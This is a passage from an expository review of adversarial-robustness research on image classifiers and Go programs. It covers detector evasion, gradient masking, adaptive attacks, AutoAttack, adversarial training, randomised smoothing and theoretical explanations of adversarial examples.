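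Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, considering an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained weights. Six detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. Against the attacker who knew everything, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. On CIFAR-10, this attacker could evade every detector with changes nobody could see.

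A learned detector has a decision boundary of its own, with "ordinary" on one side and "adversarial" on the other. To get past both models, an attacker has to cross the classifier's boundary and stay on the "ordinary" side of the detector's. With thousands of pixels to adjust, there is usually room to do both. Carlini and Wagner reduced this to a problem they had already solved by treating the detector's alarm as one more label, with the score

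(D(x) + 1) × the classifier's highest score

D is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. If the highest score is 6, for dog, and D is 0.5, the alarm scores 9 and becomes the combined classifier's answer. If D is −0.5, the alarm scores 3 and the answer is dog. The attacker can run the usual attack on this combined classifier with dog as the target, and any image that succeeds fools both the original classifier and the detector.

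A detector by Zhitao Gong and colleagues caught 98% of adversarial MNIST digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector together evaded detection every time, and increased the average L2 change to the images only from 2.05 to 2.31. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from neural networks were the least effective of those they tested.

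Another detector worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of MNIST images are almost always black, and standard attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the detector could not distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones.

The most effective detector ran the network 30 times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and flagged the input if the outputs varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first combined attack. They then wrote a new loss to find changes that produced the target label in many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger, but they were still invisible. The detector would have looked fairly robust if Carlini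 and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt.

### Three sources of gradient masking

In nine papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), researchers said their defences could withstand a white-box attacker but did not prove it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested all nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), keeping to the bounds each paper had set. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The masking had three sources, and Athalye and colleagues used a different technique for each.

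Some defences process the image with a non-differentiable step, which has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero.

Attackers can use backward pass differentiable approximation to get around a defence that includes a step with no useful gradient. They run the real defence to get the model's answer, but replace that step with a smooth one that does nearly the same thing when they calculate the gradient. If the step only cleans up the image, its output is close to its input, so they can calculate the gradient as if the step did nothing.

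Suppose the owner of the four-pixel cat detector rounds every pixel to one decimal place before classifying it. The cat (0.20, 0.75, 0.50, 0.40) becomes (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4), and the cat score minus the dog score is 0.3. The true slope is now zero almost everywhere. An attacker who ignores the rounding gets the old slopes (2, −1, 3, −2) and moves each pixel by 0.06 in the direction that lowers the difference. The result, (0.14, 0.81, 0.44, 0.46), rounds to (0.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.5), which gives a difference of −0.4 and the label dog.

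**Randomness.** Other defences resize the image at random or switch off random parts of the network. A gradient calculated for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws using expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. The developers of one defence, which randomly resized and padded images, had dismissed an attack over more of the possible draws as "computationally impossible". The averaged attack cut its accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model got the image wrong in all ten trials.

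**Unstable gradients.** A defence may also feed an image through a long chain of calculations, each using the output of the last. The gradient through the chain is the product of many slopes, so it can become too small or too large to guide an attack. A hundred slopes of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷. Defences of this kind often use an image generator to replace the input with a similar image that is typical of the generator's output. The attacker can search among images that the generator can produce, since the defence should leave those unchanged, or can again calculate the gradient as if the replacement step did nothing.

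These are the results for four of the defences:

| Defence | Source of masking | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Non-differentiable step | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches and similar methods (ImageNet) | Non-differentiable step and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
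| PixelDefend, which uses an image generator (CIFAR-10) | Unstable gradients | 46% | 9% |

The attack worked only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, which also uses an image generator. The generator could produce adversarial examples, so a perfect version of the defence would have let them through. The real version reproduced images imperfectly, which spoiled some of the adversarial examples.

The two methods that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the reported figure.

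### The attacker moves second

These defences had little in common technically, but most failed for the same reason. A defender has to commit to a design, which an attacker can then study to look for an input that beats it. Let F be the entire system, including its classifier, detectors, cleaning steps and random draws. The attacker looks for a permitted change δ that maximises loss(F(x + δ), y). Adding a defence changes F and therefore the problem the attacker has to solve, but developers had mostly tested their defences with attacks designed for the old F.

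An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence, with knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker must design it after the defence is final. If the developers change the defence in response, they need a new adaptive attack to test it, just as someone who has tuned a model on its test data needs new test data.

Developers find it hard to test their own defences well. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues point out that people who have spent a long time building a defence readily believe it works, especially when the first attacks fail. They estimated that researchers published only one paper re-testing defences for every ten proposing new ones. Re-testing was also tedious, because seven of the ten detectors had no public code, and rewriting the code for the ICLR defences took five times as long as attacking them.

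### Rules for testing a defence

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is not working properly:

- One gradient step fools the model more often than many steps.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one who has them.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing a larger change does not raise the success rate.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change.

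A test of a defence is probably flawed if an attacker with more options seems to do no better than one with fewer, or fails at something that must be possible. The original test of thermometer encoding showed such a sign. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had 80% accuracy against the developers' white-box attack but only 67% against images transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues later cut the accuracy to 30%, which was lower than adversarial training achieved alone.

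Carlini and colleagues turned these signs into a longer checklist. Developers of a defence should say which attackers it is meant to stop, attack the whole system at once, and publish the code and the trained model. They should double the number of attack steps to see whether the success rate rises. If the defence is random, they should first fix the random choices and confirm that the attack works, then bring the randomness back gradually. They should try any new attack on a model known to be weak, since an attack that fails there is faulty. If the defence rejects suspicious inputs, they should report how many harmless ones it rejects too.

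Carlini and colleagues warned against following the list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the best defences did not.

### Thirteen more defences

Almost none of the defences in the 2017 study had faced an adaptive attack from their own developers, but about a third of defences had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each based on a different idea, to see whether their reported results were now reliable. They got past all thirteen and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended model. One group of developers didn't reply when sent the findings, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

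Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Three of the cases show what was missing:

- **k-Winners-Take-All** keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image make the scores jump. Its developers wanted to make the gradient useless. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations at every step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training.
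- **The Odds are Odd** is a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how the scores shift. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Ordinary attacks stand out because they either stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label, or produce unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of a real picture with a different label, while averaging over the noise. The detector then caught none.
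- **A generative classifier** used so much randomness that it mislabelled unaltered MNIST digits 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could simply keep submitting the same image until it made a mistake.

Another defence included a step that calculated log(exp(y)). Mathematically this leaves y unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradient unstable, and removing the step was enough to break the defence.

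Testing a defence with an adaptive attack is not enough if the attack is a poor one. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that some versions of the ideas behind the defences might improve robustness. Their evidence is about the original tests, which could not have shown whether the ideas could work.

### AutoAttack

A strong standard attack would at least catch the worst mistakes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into one test, AutoAttack, that runs without tuning. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's predicted label, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients.

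Ordinary projected gradient descent takes steps of a fixed size, which someone has to choose. The improved version starts with large steps, twice the bound ε, to explore the permitted region. At set points, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss or the best result has stopped improving.

One of the two versions also uses a new loss. For a correctly classified image it is

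−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 10, 7 and 5, the loss is −3/5, or −0.6. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −300/500, which is still −0.6. Huge scores therefore no longer make the attack fail, as they did with distilled networks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack and had used it on more than 120 defended models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for a model, since another attack may reduce accuracy further than AutoAttack does.

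Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Croce and Hein's view is compatible with this, since they call AutoAttack a minimum test that every new defence should pass. Later results support this caution. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test defences, cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It also cites a benchmark on which the best language-model agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code.

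### Finding out why an attack failed

Maura Pintor, Biggio and colleagues also worked on this problem in 2022. They looked for measurable signs in a failed attack that show what needs repair, and called them indicators of attack failure. For example, if the loss varies erratically between steps, the gradient is unreliable, and the remedy is to average it over many random draws. Another indicator is "silent success", where the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that the model classifies correctly. This is caused by a programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in widely used attack software.

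In his keynote, Biggio showed results for four published defences, including distillation and k-Winners-Take-All. Their robust accuracy fell from between 35% and 94% under the faulty attacks to between 0% and 9% under the repaired ones.

Gradient masking still misleads researchers. Talluri describes work from 2025 on defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each picture before classifying it. These defences seemed robust until testers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

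### When a partial defence is enough

Most of these tests assumed an attacker with full knowledge and plenty of time, and many real attackers have neither. The detector that switched off random units caught 95% of adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and colleagues nonetheless call stopping an unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and later regretted not saying so explicitly.

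But the same guide says that the right test depends on the purpose. Someone protecting a spam filter from people who can't inspect it needs a different test from someone measuring the worst case for a self-driving car. A defence can also be useful if it only makes attacks harder. The random detector made a white-box attack about as hard as an attack by transfer, though both still worked.

Biggio considers defences most promising where inputs have few features and attackers can change little. His example is a firewall against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into text submitted to a website. As with malware, the altered command must still run, which limits the attacker's options. Training the firewall's classifier to resist altered commands raised its robustness from 40% to over 90%.

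Partial defences therefore seem worth having when their developers can say which attackers they stop and have tested them against those attackers. Most of the image defences failed a stricter test, which their developers had chosen by claiming to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the defended model. Relying on attackers to stay ignorant is risky, since one skilled person can publish an attack for others to run.

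## From 2017: adversarial training and certified defences

When Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences in 2018, the two that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. In adversarial training, the developer makes adversarial examples against the model as it learns and trains it on them. Other researchers worked on certified defences, which come with a proof that no change to the input within a stated bound alters the model's answer.

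### Training on one-step attacks

Szegedy and colleagues had mixed adversarial examples into training data in 2013, but their L-BFGS search was too slow to run for every image. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make fresh adversarial examples at every training step. They trained the network to minimise

½ · J(θ, x, y) + ½ · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y)

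The first term is the loss on the ordinary image, and the second is the loss on the same image after a one-step attack computed with the network's current weights.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this cut a maxout network's error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size, but their error rates on adversarial examples stayed at 86.2% and 90.4%, because random noise rarely produces a difficult image.

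Stronger attacks undid most of this progress. The ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained in this way withstood the one-step attack but almost always failed against an iterated one. One-step training lowers the loss at a single point near each image, which the network can do by changing its scores so that the gradient at the original image points in a harmless direction. Adversarial examples between the image and that point remain. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε overfitted to a narrow set of altered images and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. With a small ε, the loss is close to linear within the bound, so one step finds much the same adversarial examples as many steps.

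### Minimising the worst-case loss

Mądry and colleagues started from a definition of what a robust model should achieve. They looked for the weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging permitted change to each image. The developer then chooses weights that minimise the average of these worst-case losses. If the worst-case loss is small for an image, no permitted change can fool the network on it.

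For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer. The worst change lowers the correct label's lead by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The four-pixel cat detector has weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, whose absolute values sum to 8, so with ε = 0.05 its lead falls by 0.40, from 0.35 to −0.05. A detector that used only 3c − 2d would have a lead of 0.70 on the same picture, and the worst change would lower it by only 0.25, to 0.45. Training on the worst case favours weights like the second detector's, provided that they also work on the other training images.

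A deep network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent to approximate the worst case. The training loop has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within ε of the original, then attack it with several steps of projected gradient descent against the current weights.
3. Calculate the loss on the attacked images, using their correct labels.
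4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then repeat with a new batch.

The fourth step treats the attacked images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the loss at the worst attack. Deep networks are not perfectly smooth and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

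For MNIST, the attack took 40 steps of 0.01 with a bound of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, it took 7 steps of 2 brightness levels with a bound of 8. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest projected gradient descent tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest transfer from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

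The same CIFAR-10 network design had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training, about 8 points higher than after adversarial training. Adversarial training also required a bigger network, because the decision boundary has to pass around a whole box of permitted changes to each image and so needs a more complicated shape. Small networks trained adversarially assigned every image the same label, even though ordinary training of the same networks worked well. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made a standard network ten times wider.

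The attack uses most of the compute in adversarial training, since each of its steps requires another gradient calculation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the compute for a training step at nine times the usual amount when the attack takes ten steps, as is now common.

Training for longer can also make the network less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy on attacked test images jumped when the size of the weight adjustments first dropped, at the hundredth pass through the data, and then declined as training continued. Researchers call this decline robust overfitting. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, balances the loss on ordinary images against the loss on attacked ones. Talluri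 cites work from 2025 showing that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings, so a model trained this way still needs careful testing.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no proof of robustness, and exact proofs were too slow for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved a method by Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues that avoids analysing the network. It turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one with a robustness guarantee.

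The new classifier makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each, drawn independently for every pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels each copy, and the new classifier outputs the most common label. A small adversarial change has little effect on this vote because the noise is much larger than the change.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". When an attacker changes the image by δ, every noisy copy shifts by δ too. The guarantee has to hold for every base classifier consistent with the 90% figure, including the one most favourable to the attacker.

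That classifier would label the copies furthest in the direction of the attack as "dog", since moving the cloud adds the most copies there. Its decision boundary is therefore flat and at right angles to δ. In a normal distribution, 90% of the values lie below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so the boundary is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 away from the image. If the attacker moves the image by 0.30, the boundary is 0.34 away, and about 75% of the copies get the label "cat". If the attacker moves it by 0.64, the image is on the boundary and the vote is tied, but any smaller change leaves "cat" with a majority.

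The general formula for the guaranteed radius, measured in L2 distance, is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B is the probability of the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the centre. In the example, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If the other 10% of copies were split evenly between "dog" and "fox", p_B would be 0.05 and the radius would rise to about 0.73. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

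Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates them. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 new ones to find a value that p_A almost certainly exceeds. It allows for the possibility that all the remaining copies belong to one other label. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "cat", p_A is at least 0.897 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 0.63. If p_A might be below one half, the method gives no answer. Because the proof relies on an estimate, it has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1% per image.

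The base classifier must be able to recognise noisy images, so they trained it on images with noise of the same size. These are some of their results on ImageNet:

| Guaranteed L2 radius | Noise σ | Images classified correctly with this guarantee | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger guarantees but hides more of the image. In 2019 this was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs, and it did better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10.

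Calculating the guarantee took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics card. Classifying a photograph without a guarantee took only 0.15 seconds, because 100 copies were enough, but the classifier then gave no answer for 12% of the images. An attacker could increase that percentage by moving images close to the point where the vote is tied.

A proof can also be unreliable because the software that produces it has bugs. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

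### Robust accuracy in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones to find out how much clean accuracy they had lost. In this table, the robust accuracies are those under AutoAttack, and the last column gives the average loss compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design:

| Images and bound | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best clean accuracy of any ordinary model | Average loss of clean accuracy |
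|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has small pictures like CIFAR-10's but a hundred labels instead of ten. The best models still get a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong under a change of 8 brightness steps, and more than a third of ImageNet photographs wrong under a change of 4.

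The last column measures the accuracy lost to adversarial training better than the gap to the best ordinary model does, because that model usually has a different design and sometimes far more training data. The column is still approximate, because Bunzel had to use a related design for comparison with about half of the models. With only exact matches, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14 points, while the other figures change by half a point or less. The loss has also shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of new robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024.

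The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records were already about two years old when Bunzel compiled them. They are also much higher than typical results. The 98 models tested on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ bound average 53.44% robust accuracy.

Studies of new training methods often report even lower figures because they compare small networks under equal conditions. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, alone and with each of eight additions. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 43.40% to 47.28%. Their own addition, which rescales signals inside the network, scored highest. It raised accuracy by 9.5 points against 20 steps of projected gradient descent but by only 3 points against AutoAttack.

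### Would larger models solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked why such a simple problem as CIFAR-10 remained unsolved. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million pictures, which they made with image generators because CIFAR-10 itself is too small. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that would remain no matter how large both became. The other letters are constants. Better synthetic pictures lower both B and E.

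The formula showed that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few pictures. By correcting this, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about 1 point with the same amount of computing and a network less than a third the size. Their largest network, which they trained on 500 million pictures, reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time.

But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic pictures. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. These estimates are a long extrapolation, since all their experiments together used somewhat more than 10²² calculations, and a better training method could change them.

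To investigate the remaining errors, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. Their average accuracy was about 64%, 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would also have recognised every picture the network got right, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

They judged 727 of the attacked pictures to be invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some showed nothing recognisable, while 39% now looked like a different object, and most of the people gave these the same wrong label as the network did. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

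A change of 8 brightness steps can therefore alter what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, at least when the attack targets a robust network. A perfect score on this test would require a model to ignore changes that people reasonably respond to. The exact human figure is uncertain because it comes from three researchers who knew the purpose of the test. But the gap of about 17 points on valid pictures is too large for faulty pictures alone to explain.

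### Changes the model was not trained for

Each of these results applies to one kind and size of change. Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks on changes of other sizes and found that accuracy was as good or better when the changes were smaller than those used in training. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply when changes went just beyond its training bound of 0.3.

Different distances also permit very different changes. Besides the L2 and L∞ distances, researchers use the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the individual changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and these are the largest changes that three common bounds allow, in brightness steps out of 255:

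| Bound | If only one value changes | If all values change equally |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| L2 0.5 | 127 | 2.3 |
| L1 4 | 255 | 0.3 |

Training against the first bound includes no inputs in which one value changes by 127 steps, and training against the second includes none in which every value changes by 8. Robustness to one bound may still partly carry over to the other. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an L∞ bound, and it kept fairly good accuracy against L2 changes large enough to confuse a person. However, they tested this only with projected gradient descent, which may have missed some adversarial examples.

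An L1 budget limits the total change to an input, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few values or spread it out. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept this total fixed and also limited how much each value could change. Against ordinary models, attacks kept a median of 97% of their success when no value could change by more than 32 steps, and often far fewer. The effect of the per-value limit varied more among adversarially trained models, so testing a model with one way of distributing the change may not reveal how it responds to another.

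Models score much lower on tests that combine several kinds of change than on tests with one. Talluri evaluated leading CIFAR-10 models under several distances and found that accuracy against the most damaging kind of change was 23.5 points below the average. He also cites a 2023 benchmark by Sihui Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst of these for each model, accuracy was below that of random guessing. Developers can train a model on several kinds of change at once, but this doesn't guarantee that it will resist other kinds.

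Certificates have the same limit, but it is explicit in the guarantee. A guaranteed L2 radius of 0.5 is small for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes them all equally, the guarantee covers only about a third of a brightness step per value. The L∞ bound that RobustBench uses for ImageNet allows changes of up to 4 steps per value, or an L2 distance of about 6 if every value changes by 4. The guarantee also doesn't cover a sticker on a stop sign, or a photograph shifted by one pixel, when the L2 change is larger than the radius.

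### Adversarial opponents in Go

Building a robust system looks easier in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture stones by surrounding them. An attacker can make only legal moves. The best programs play far better than any person, and they learn by playing against themselves, which should expose their weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary in thousands of games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its next move but had no access to the network's weights.

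Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a second adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captured the ring while KataGo failed to detect the danger.

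This second adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, though its training used less than 14% as much compute as KataGo's. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. But it played Go badly and lost to amateurs. Human experts learned its strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training games, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was adversarial training over nine rounds, in which they trained an adversary to beat the current program, trained the program to beat that adversary, and repeated. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in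 case the weakness came from the network's design. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | New adversary's method | Positions searched per move by the program | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions, December 2023 version | Getting the program to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
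| Nine rounds of adversarial training | A long ring, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new methods were variations on the old one. People find the differences between the rings subtle and can defend against all of them about equally well, but the programs had learned to recognise only the versions they had seen. The type of network was not the cause of the weakness, because even the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer, which had learned entirely from its own games and which the adversary had never played.

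The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary's win rate against the program trained over nine rounds fell from 81% to 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. But training this adversary took less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program.

Tseng and colleagues found that teaching a program to beat any one fixed adversary took little computing. Finding new adversaries for it to train against took 18 times as much over the nine rounds. They suggest that a program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks, which would require a method of finding them that uses much less computing.

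## From 2018: explanations of why adversarial examples exist

By 2018 researchers had reliable ways to find adversarial examples and one defence that partly worked, but they did not agree on why such examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed the nearly linear behaviour of deep networks. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that some adversarial examples lie where the network is far from linear, and that less linear networks have not turned out to be more robust.

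Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, give four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists, one exists but takes too much training data to find, one exists but takes too much computing to find, or researchers haven't found the right method yet. Two other explanations concern the patterns a classifier learns and how it stores them.

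### Errors near almost every input

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task whose data distribution is known exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it, allowing each point to move only along its own sphere. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point on the inner sphere. That is very close compared with the 1.25 between the nearest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere.

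Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a few errors has this problem. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is p and there are n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in randomised smoothing. The reason is that in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. A random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of points wrong. The errors are furthest from everything else if they form a single cap around one pole. To hold 1% of the points, the cap must start 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from it. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to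 about 1 in 600,000.

Three networks of very different sizes all came close to this limit. With unlimited training data, the simplest could learn the task perfectly and then had no adversarial examples.

Real images leave more room for robustness. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST digits but was an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. Geometry therefore doesn't explain why ordinary training produces networks that are so much less robust than they could be.

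Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It applies to any label that the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. For a random image from that class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that an adversarial example exists within an L2 distance of ε is at least

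1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over all possible images. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and a change of size 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. In a CIFAR-10 picture, that is less than 5 brightness steps per value. But pictures of cats are not spread evenly. If they used only half the range of each of the 3,072 values, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until the change reached about 85 steps per value.

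So the result depends on how varied the images are, which nobody knows exactly. Shafahi and colleagues also showed that more pixels alone don't make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that the best possible robustness grows in proportion to the image. A digit enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels has about as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, yet the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere results as a warning, but probably not enough to explain practical adversarial examples.

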